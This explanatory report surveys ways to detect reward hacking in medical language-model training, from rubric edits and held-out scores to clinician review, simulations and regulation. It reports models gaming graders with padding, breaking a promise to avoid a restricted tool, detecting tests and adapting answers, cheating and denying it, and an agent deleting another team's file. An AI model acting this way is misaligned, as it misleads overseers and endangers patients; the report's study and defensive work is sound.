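The check that takes the least compute involves no training. Developers change each of the untrained model's answers in a known way and have the grader score both versions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for 300 clinical cases with three ways of combining the same criteria: the usual weighted sum, groups that an answer must meet in full, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses. The figures are average changes in reward on a 100-point scale.

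| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is the control and shouldn't affect the reward, but it added about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds clearly more than this, so an empty mention raises the reward. The effects of adding a needless test and removing key advice are not clearly distinguishable from the paraphrase's effect, which is also a problem because a good reward would fall sharply in both cases. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice and gains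 the name of one item scores 6.4 points higher.

Scoring the original answers and six edits of each takes 2,100 gradings. The training run that followed needed about 154,000 (300 steps × 64 questions × 8 answers), so the check increases the number of gradings by little more than 1 percent.

It predicts the effects of training less well. In other fields, the researchers repeated two kinds of edit and measured how training with the weighted sum changed appropriateness, using four general criteria.

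| Field | Naming an item | Adding relevant material nobody asked for | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

A developer who tried only the naming edit would have found no problem with the science reward, since 195 of the 300 naming edits in science left it unchanged. Adding unrequested material raised the reward in every field, including writing, where training improved the answers. The check shows which features raise a reward, but not whether a policy will learn to produce them or how much harm that would do. A reward that does better on the check can still be unsafe. Training with ProRubric lowered appropriateness in medicine even though ProRubric penalized the needless test.

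Developers can use the same edits to test a proposed repair. One repair was to add a criterion that the answer stay on topic and suit the user. The grader marked this criterion as unmet in 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers, 56.3 percent after a paraphrase, and 57.1 percent after deletion of the key sentence, so the criterion barely detects missing advice. Adding rubric terms raised the share to 81.7 percent, and inserting a mildly inappropriate recommendation raised it to 80.5 percent. The criterion evidently penalizes added text, whether or not it is harmful. It improved the trained model, but it would do little to protect the vital decision.

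### Keeping a second score out of training

During training, developers can save the policy at regular intervals and score each saved version, or checkpoint, on criteria that training never uses. They look for the point where the training score rises while the score on these other criteria falls.

The second score has to measure something different from the first. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training used neither the coverage criteria nor the appropriateness criteria. Coverage rose, but appropriateness fell by more than half. A developer who had held out only the coverage criteria would have thought the run had succeeded.

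Checks that use the right criteria can give an early warning. The researchers scored 300 conversations every 50 steps, and most of the fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum had happened by the first check. ProRubric's model scored 50.3 at that check but ended at 35.3. A single early check would therefore have revealed the problem with the weighted sum but made ProRubric look much safer than it was.

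Scoring a few hundred answers at each checkpoint takes few resources, but writing the criteria takes physicians' time. The score also becomes less independent each time developers use it to pick a checkpoint or adjust the reward, because they are then selecting for it. If they add the same criteria to the reward, they need new criteria for the second score.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no grader while it runs. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token it might write. At every checkpoint, the policy answers 300 questions ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. These answers show what the policy writes when it has the criteria in front of it. The same policy then computes how likely it would have been to write each answer with the rubric and without it:

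gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more likely. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The gap is −0.3, so without the rubric the policy gives a typical token about 74 percent (e^−0.3) of the probability it has with the rubric. If training brings the gap to −0.1, the figure rises to 90 percent. The policy has then "internalized" the criteria, in the sense that it tends to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. If the policy learns to fool the grader instead, training no longer pushes it toward those answers, so the gap should stop closing or widen again.

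In the four main runs, the gap followed the reference panel's score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that climb and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in mid-training, but the training reward kept rising until the last or second-last checkpoint and so didn't reveal the decline. The gap also gave a useful stopping point for the two larger policies, although no run was repeated.

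Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the gap could close misleadingly, either because the answers written with the rubric were getting worse or because the policy was learning to write long answers. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score for the answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, about twice the best score the policy reached without the rubric. Answers grew most in the runs with the weak grader, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, yet the gap stopped closing in those runs.

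Generating 3,000 answers at each of twenty checkpoints would add about 6 percent to the million answers the policy writes during a medical run. Measuring the exploitation rate, by contrast, requires three frontier models to grade every answer used.

The gap can help developers detect a policy that is fooling the grader, but it misses faults in the rubric because the rubric defines the target. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges who didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

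### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to search the questions, answers and scores recorded during training for reward hacking. They tested it on the CHERRL runs, where they had planted the bias and could calculate when the policy began to exploit it. The agent saw each answer with its training step, question, rubric and total score, but not how much of the score came from the planted bonus.

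The agent compares answers from early and late in training and forms a hypothesis about what has changed, for example that later answers more often end with an offer of further help. It counts the answers with that feature at several steps in between, then examines the steps where the count starts to rise. Wang and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler monitor, an AI model that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The reference dates are ranges because they depend on how common a trick must be before it counts.

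| Run | Hacking began | Agent's date | Simple monitor's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 91–95 | 86 | None |
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | None |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | None |
| General tasks, words | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| General tasks, layout | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| General tasks, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's date fell within the range in four runs and was 5 or 6 steps early in the other two. The simple monitor found nothing in any of the medical runs, even when it was shown the scores. A friendly closing sentence looks harmless in a single medical answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in many answers.

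The agent's false-alarm rate is unknown because all six test runs contained hacking. Wang and colleagues could have tested for false alarms on their two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias, and on their training with no planted bias. Early alarms in the hacked runs suggest that false alarms are a real risk. One general-purpose coding agent, given the same logs, dated the medical self-praise to step 158, about 300 steps too early, because it took longer answers as the sign of hacking.

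The agent was also better at identifying when the hacking began than at explaining it. It described the HealthBench word bias as an increase in length, even though its evidence included the phrase "feel free". A version of the agent built on a different model described the medical self-praise as a formatting template. A developer who relied on these descriptions could fix the wrong part of the reward.

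Each search cost about 5 cents, so it is easy to repeat. But the agent worked retrospectively and could compare earlier answers with later ones, so the results don't show how soon it would notice hacking during a live run. The planted tricks also produce phrases that spread through the log and can be counted, but a policy that gradually stops giving urgent advice would produce no such phrase. Wang and colleagues accept that subtler hacks may require outside evaluation or human review.

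People can follow the same procedure without the agent by finding a feature that has become common, measuring it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely around the steps where it spreads. Reading only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. An early version of the agent did that and concluded that the hacking began at step 631, the end of the run, when it had begun around step 116.

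### Comparing whole answers with the untrained model's

Comparing the current policy's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric, can expose both a fooled grader and a faulty rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed each judge model every pair of answers in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. Across three medical training runs with the weighted sum, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 65.7 percent of the pairs where its preference counted, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6 percent.

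The comparison needs two judgments per pair, and a few hundred pairs are enough to detect differences this large. It can also be repeated during training. Ryu and colleagues found that a policy trained on coverage won a steadily smaller share of comparisons as training continued, even after coverage had levelled off.

However, the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues tested a variant of FORK, their reward for precision as well as coverage, in which an AI model wrote the precision criteria for each question before training. With the judge instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, the policy won 20.7 percent of comparisons with the untrained model. With different instructions, it won 88.6 percent. A developer could make a failed run look successful by rewording these instructions. Settling them before training prevents this, but doesn't establish that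 they were the right ones.

### When to stop training

If a reliable score peaks partway through training, developers can keep the checkpoint from the peak. In the medical run with the weak grader, the best checkpoint was step 200 according to HealthBench, step 250 according to both the panel and the self-internalization gap, and the end of training according to the training reward.

Stopping early helped modestly. The HealthBench score was 1.5 points higher at step 200 than at step 450, but the policy trained with the strong grader did better than either without stopping early. Early stopping limits the damage from a weak grader but doesn't provide the gains of training with a better one. Across the three sizes of medical policy, using the gap to choose a checkpoint lost at most 0.13 percent on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for choosing the checkpoint with the highest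 training reward.

Sometimes training has no good stopping point. With the weighted-sum reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness was higher before training than at any checkpoint, so a developer who chose a model by appropriateness would keep the untrained one. The sensible response would be to change the reward.

### Updating the criteria as the policy changes

Another option is to repair the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called OnlineRubrics. Before each update, the current policy and an earlier version of it (either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step) each answer a question eight times. An AI model compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. It is instructed to separate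 helpful answers from those that game the system. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which are used with the original ones to calculate the reward.

Comparing answers can produce new rubric criteria for faults that nobody predicted. For example, a rubric might award 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. If one answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, both get full marks until the comparison produces a criterion that distinguishes them.

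Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument:

error in the training update ≤ a factor that depends on the policy × total weight of the missing criteria

Finding missing criteria lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the grader marks them correctly. The first assumption fails where one missed decision can make the rest of an answer useless.

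OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8 percent over fixed rubrics on general and scientific questions with human-written rubrics, but it helped less in medicine. When Ryu and colleagues used it to train a policy on RubricHub's medical questions, the policy still won only about one in ten comparisons with the untrained model, and its answers were more than three times as long. It met more of the criteria that reward including something than a policy trained with fixed rubrics did. On criteria that reward avoiding something, it scored 36.9 percent, about the same as with fixed rubrics (37.2) and below the untrained model (40.4).

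The size of the original rubrics may explain part of the difference. Rezaei and colleagues' rubrics averaged 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for scientific ones, so the eight added criteria made up about a third or more of the list. RubricHub's medical rubrics have over 30 criteria, so eight more would make up about a fifth, and a policy could still score well by meeting the others.

Three passes through the 12,519 medical questions, with eight comparisons per question, would require about 300,000 comparisons. Because the rubric changes, a reward of 0.6 late in training also may not represent the same quality as 0.6 early on. Developers who use this method therefore have a greater need for a second scoring method that stays fixed.

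### Do the judges share blind spots?

Nearly all these checks rely on AI judges at some point. Even the self-internalization gap, which uses no judge when it runs, is supported so far by its agreement with a panel of AI models. If the judges overlook the same faults as the training grader, a hacked policy could pass every check. Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

The science results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show that different judges don't always make the same errors. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compared the same 300 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the untrained model and one from a policy trained with the weighted sum. DeepSeek preferred the trained policy in 262 pairs and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained policy in 15, and had no stable preference in the rest.

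DeepSeek preferred the trained model's answers overall even though it detected their padding. When it graded the answers on separate criteria, at most 1 percent of the trained answers it had preferred passed the test for padding and repetition, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained model's answers. It apparently preferred the trained answers because they were more complete. On a separate measure of how much scientific content an answer covers, the trained model scored 62.9 and the untrained model scored 51.8.

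This disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to value completeness, and adding more judges wouldn't settle it. A researcher surveying a field might agree with DeepSeek, while one with a narrow question might agree with GPT-5.6-luna. With either judge alone, developers would have confidently reached a conclusion that the other judge contradicted. Using two judges from different companies at least lets developers see that the result depends on the judge.

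Agreement between judges is harder to interpret, because judges do share errors, and those errors tend to be lenient. Leniency is more likely to hide a decline than to produce a false one, so when several judges agree, a finding of no decline deserves less trust than a finding of decline. In medicine, both judges found a decline. This result also runs against the tendency of AI judges to favour longer answers, although the instructions did ask them to consider unnecessary length. The decline is therefore fairly credible, but its size remains uncertain.

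### What clinicians have validated

Researchers have tested some of the graders behind these checks against clinicians' judgments, but they have not tested the checks themselves this way. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with medical experts, the panel's unanimous rejections, which define the exploitation rate, scored 80.5 out of 100, about the same as its individual members. DeepSeek, the main judge of appropriateness, agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another. These tests support using the graders on ordinary answers, but neither included answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a grader, where graders are most likely to fail.

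No clinicians checked the edited medical answers. Wang and colleagues, who are not clinicians, confirmed the onset of hacking by labelling 120 samples themselves. It would be a more direct test if physicians compared answers from the trained and untrained models without knowing which model wrote each one. If they preferred the untrained model 65 percent of the time, about 90 independent comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

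| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it misses | Validation against clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers before training | About 2,000 gradings | Empty or harmful changes that raise the reward, and harmful ones that don't lower it | Tricks nobody thought to try; whether the policy will learn them | None |
| Second score kept out of training | A few hundred gradings per checkpoint, plus writing the criteria | A fall in qualities that the training rubric leaves out | Anything both sets of criteria omit | Physicians wrote the criteria; the main judge agrees with them fairly well on ordinary answers |
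| Self-internalization gap | About 3,000 answers per checkpoint, no grader | A policy that is fooling its grader | A faulty rubric | None; tested against an AI panel |
| Log-reading agent | About 5 cents per search | Phrases, tones and layouts that spread during training | Probably missing advice; false-alarm rate unknown | None; tested on planted biases |
| Rubric-free comparison | Two judgments per pair | Worse answers, whether the grader or the rubric is at fault | Faults the judge overlooks; results vary with its instructions | None for whole-answer preferences |
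| Early stopping | Almost nothing beyond the score it uses | Decline after a mid-training peak | A reward that does harm from the start | Depends on the score |
| Updated criteria | About eight comparisons per question at each step | Some new faults as they appear | Most of the padding in the medical test | None |

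## Which checks can be run between training and use on patients?

Most checks during training rely on AI judges. After training, developers can test the model with clinicians, records from other hospitals, simulated emergency departments and eventually real patients. These tests cost more, but they depend less on graders like the one used to train it.

### Blinded review by clinicians

In a blinded review, clinicians judge answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The cases should be new, because the model may have learned the rubrics for old ones. Such a review can expose padding, false claims that the grader accepted, and missed decisions. Missed decisions are the hardest to notice, so it would help if reviewers wrote down their own decision before reading the answer. For example, a doctor who has written "emergency department today" for a feverish baby will notice if the answer never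 recommends going there.

Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published a large comparison of this kind in 2025. Actors playing patients consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to working by text chat, and AMIE wrote longer messages. AMIE may have been better at almost everything, but specialists who generally prefer text that looks thorough would produce the same pattern of ratings. Including the untrained model's answers would at least show what the training changed.

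### Records from other hospitals

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system already in use at many American hospitals, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The developer had reported 76 to 83 percent, but Wong's group found 63 percent. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

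Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, later found that the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time using its scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62 percent with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent with only those from before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly to detect that doctors already suspected an infection. This is shortcut learning rather than reward hacking, because Epic did not train the model by reinforcement learning, but a treatment policy could rely on the same clues.

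Tests at other hospitals are much less useful for detecting a faulty reward. Padding an answer raises its rubric score regardless of where the patient lives. The AI Clinician also looked good on records from 128 other hospitals, because the method for estimating its value had the same weaknesses there.

### A simulated emergency department

A simulation can test what a model does as well as what it writes. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a simulated emergency department with 3,987 linked records, including patients, beds and medications. The model can use 24 tools, for example to look up a test result, order a drug or transfer a patient. The software logs every tool use, so a program can check whether the model actually placed an order.

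The scoring rule puts safety first:

reward = 0, if the model fails any safety-critical criterion

reward = (criteria met) ÷ (all criteria), otherwise

In the earlier fever example, one answer met six of the seven criteria but left out the advice about urgent care. Without the safety condition, this rule would give it 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86. If the urgent-care advice is safety-critical, that answer gets 0, because easy points can no longer make up for leaving the advice out. The answer that gave the advice but met only two other criteria gets 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43.

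Dent gave two models 195 tasks, three times each.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Met every criterion in all three attempts | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Failed at least one safety-critical criterion | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Met every criterion on multi-step tasks | 1.0% | 0% |

The standard is very strict because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. Tasks average about 12 criteria, so a model that independently met each one 90 percent of the time would pass only about 28 percent of tasks. The safety failures are more worrying, although both models are several generations old.

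The simulation can catch a model that describes an action without taking it, but only if something checks the log. An AI judge decides 63.5 percent of the criteria. When Dent used the log to recheck 264 of its verdicts, 63 changed, and in 46 of those the judge had credited an action that wasn't in the log. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write that it had ordered a blood test instead of ordering one.

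Bugs in the simulation are another source of unearned reward. Before the final results, Dent fixed six bugs and found that 602 verdicts of "met" should have been "not met". The fixes lowered Claude's average reward from 0.73 to 0.63 and raised GPT-5.4's from 0.26 to 0.55. These bugs only distorted a comparison between two finished models, but they would have given unearned rewards to a policy training in the simulation.

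Dent says that the reward isn't yet safe to train on. In a small pilot with ten extra tasks that called for restraint, models met 92.9 percent of the criteria. Dent raises the concern that training would teach a policy to avoid the particular overtreatments on the list instead of teaching it judgment. The high pass rate also limits what a policy can learn. If eight attempts each meet a criterion 92.9 percent of the time, all eight meet it in about 55 percent of groups, and in those groups that criterion gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A policy could also meet many of these criteria by ordering nothing.

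Even so, the pilot found dangerous errors. In four of six attempts at one task, models gave an insulin infusion for a metabolic disorder caused by alcohol, where insulin wasn't the right treatment. In two of six attempts at another, they gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient whose speech problem came from low blood sugar. However, the simulated patients don't get better or worse between actions, so HealthCraft can't show how such errors would affect them, or expose a policy that collects reward by keeping patients stable instead of helping them recover.

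### Running silently beside doctors

In a silent trial, a system makes recommendations for real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Jethro Kwong and colleagues in Toronto did this with a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. On earlier data, the model had ranked a blocked kidney above an unblocked one 90 percent of the time. In the silent trial it did so 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images all differed from the earlier data. After the team made corrections, the model scored between 85 and 91 percent on two further sets of patients.

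For a treatment policy, silent running could expose tricks that depend on how old records were stored, such as the premature discharges in the AI Clinician's simulation. If a recommendation made sense only because of such an error, a doctor could see the problem within hours. Trajectory inspection, which reviews past records case by case, is limited to what somebody wrote down. During silent running, doctors could explain why they disagree with the policy while they still remember facts it lacked, such as the lung cancer that the AI Clinician's data had no field for.

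Nobody acts on the recommendations in a silent trial, so it can't show whether patients would have done better if doctors had followed them. It could also lead evaluators to reject a policy for differing from doctors when the policy was right.

### Small supervised trials

The next step is to show the system's advice to a few clinicians who can overrule it. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues, lists what researchers should report at this stage, with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. These include errors and harms, changes made to the system during the study, and how often users departed from its advice and why. Those departures are useful for finding reward hacking because they may cluster around one kind of recommendation. The guideline covers the type of algorithm but has no separate item for the training reward.

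In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a trial in which a system trained by reinforcement learning recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, under doctors' supervision. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. These results are encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls when people with diabetes receive hospital care. With only 16 patients, the trial also had a 72 percent chance of missing a serious harm that affects one patient in 50.

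The trial also measured glucose, which is close to what an insulin policy is rewarded for controlling. The trial could show that the policy controls glucose in real patients, but not whether controlling it in this way improves their health.

### Randomized trials with patient outcomes

A randomized trial can detect harm without anyone knowing how the policy gamed its reward. In 2024 Chin Lin and colleagues reported a trial of an AI system that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. They randomly assigned 39 doctors, who treated 15,965 patients, to receive the warnings or not. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The system only gave warnings, but a trial of a policy that chooses treatments could use the same design.

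Randomization doesn't help detect reward hacking if the trial measures the same proxy as the reward. In REINFORCE, another 2024 trial, Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either no messages or text messages chosen by reinforcement learning to encourage them to take their medication. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages. Electronic pill bottles measured adherence by recording when patients opened them, and the system learned which messages worked from the same data. There is no sign that patients opened bottles without taking the pills, but if the messages had caused them to do so, both the policy's reward and the trial's main result would have improved. Using long-term blood sugar as the main outcome would have avoided this problem but required a larger trial.

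The cardiology trial of AMIE described earlier used specialists' ratings as its outcome. These ratings are better evidence than a score from the training grader, but they don't show whether the patients lived longer or felt better.

### Limits on what a system may do

Developers can also restrict a policy's actions, whatever its reward favors. Paul Festor, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues tried a mild version of this on the AI Clinician in 2022. They defined four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis treatment. The policy made three of them less often than doctors did, with no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers then added penalties for these hazards to the reward and trained a safer policy without losing estimated performance. However, a penalty only discourages an action, and these penalties cover only the four listed hazards, so the policy could still learn a new exploit.

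Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee. Instead of testing a policy on many examples, it proves that the policy obeys a rule for every input in some range. Suppose a robot steers a camera through the colon using a very simple formula:

steering = distance to right wall − 2 × distance to left wall

A positive result means "steer right". The rule is that the robot must steer right whenever the left wall is 0 to 2 mm away and the right wall is 8 to 10 mm away. The lowest possible result is 8 − 2 × 2 = 4, so the rule holds for every combination in these ranges. If the rule had to hold with the left wall up to 5 mm away, the lowest result would be 8 − 2 × 5 = −2, and the proof would fail. Real policies are neural networks, so the verifier carries such ranges through each layer of the network.

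Davide Corsi and colleagues applied this method to virtual colonoscopy in 2023. They trained 300 navigation policies with a training method that already discouraged unsafe moves, and found only three that obeyed all the safety rules. A developer who picked a policy by its average reward could easily have chosen one of the other 297.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3 percent of the applied ones reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests aligned with regulations. It found no report of a policy trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously on a living patient. In the few studies that tried the same task both ways, success rates on a physical robot ranged from 10 points higher to 50 points lower than in simulation. Such differences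 also matter for formal verification, because a proof about sensor readings doesn't protect the patient if the sensor measures a distance wrongly.

Verification is also of little use for a medical chatbot. A rule can cover every distance between 0 and 2 mm, but nobody knows how to write one that covers every sentence that would mislead a worried parent. Developers can still verify narrower parts of a system, such as a program that blocks any drug order above a maximum dose. This limits the harm, but a policy whose reward increases with overtreatment would still have an incentive to overtreat and might recommend the maximum dose allowed.

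### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device based on its intended purpose. Software that recommends treatment to patients usually counts as a device. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A general chatbot that a company doesn't market for medical use may fall outside the rules, even though millions of people ask it medical questions.

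For devices, the FDA looks mainly at evidence that the finished product is safe and effective for its stated use. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI recommends that manufacturers also describe how they trained the model, including the optimization methods. This should lead developers to tell the FDA about the reward. But guidance isn't binding, and this draft doesn't require companies to publish the reward for hospitals or patients.

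The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an independent body, which covers most software that guides treatment. The developer must then state in the technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for". Authorities and the independent body can see this, but the Act doesn't require developers to give it to doctors. A developer might also write "accurate and helpful medical advice", which describes the goal rather than the proxy rewarded in training. To judge the risk of reward hacking, a reviewer would need the reward formula, the identity of the grader and some of the rubrics.

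A company that builds a medical product on someone else's language model may be unable to describe the reward behind most of the product's behavior. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep information about what a model optimizes for and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but it doesn't require them to give it to companies that build on the model.

Under the 2024 text of the European rules, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply to them directly.

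### Retraining an approved system

A manufacturer might retrain an approved system with a new reward, perhaps because the old one made its answers too long. In the United States, it may be able to do so under a predetermined change control plan, which it submits with the device. According to FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

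The guidance has no special rule for a new reward, so whether the change is covered depends on the plan. A plan that covers only retraining on newer data with the same method doesn't cover changing the reward. The manufacturer must then decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer usually needs to make a new submission. If the FDA has authorized a plan that specifically includes changes to the reward, it has agreed to the tests in advance.

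Those tests might not detect a new form of reward hacking. Suppose the plan requires a chatbot to recognize at least 95 percent of emergencies in a fixed set of cases. After retraining on a rubric, the chatbot still passes, but it now gives the emergency advice on the third page of its answer. A plan that allows new rewards should therefore include blinded comparisons with the approved version, on cases that developers didn't use in training.

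European law has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after approval. Changes that the developer specified in advance don't require a new assessment, but other substantial changes do.

### Models that recognize tests

All tests before use assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks to change what each believed about its grader. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. A model may suspect a test if it reads such a claim in its instructions,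 but it has less reason to if it learned the claim in training.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The researchers tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each version used the tool anyway.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
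|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. It became honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. These figures show that more reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They don't describe a product people use now, because OpenAI had not given either version safety training and o3 is an old model.

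Reading the model's reasoning would catch only some of this behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that in tests designed to bring it out, the two o3 versions mentioned their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took the action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Models can also recognize a test of reward-seeking. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

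A medical chatbot with this tendency might give urgent advice first when a question looks like a benchmark case, but not when a parent writes in fragments. Benchmark cases are often easy to recognize because they are neat and self-contained. Silent trials use real records, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Developers can also run the same cases with and without a sentence saying that they are a test. If the answers change, the test results are a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

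### Do the newest models still cheat?

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

More recent results look much better. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated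 least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement on more realistic work. It simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it had changed several parts of training, including how it graded the model during reinforcement learning.

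The newest models are also better at recognizing tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes OpenAI's warning about this in December. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely reports how this awareness changed the model's behavior. The model could have acted more cautiously, or simply pointed out that a scenario was artificial.

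In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, although it may have suspected a test anyway. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On a separate coding task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw.

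The newest models probably do cheat less, but by an uncertain amount. A more basic limitation for medicine is that Gray Swan's test looks only for agents that tamper with a scorer, cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A model that puts the word "ambulance" after three pages of correct advice does none of these things on purpose, and the published results include no medical tasks. A hospital could choose the model with the lowest cheating rate, train it further on a flawed rubric and get the same long answers that researchers got from small models.

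### Why test a medical model outside medicine?

Training on medical questions can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then misbehaved on unrelated questions. One trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers got similar results with reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

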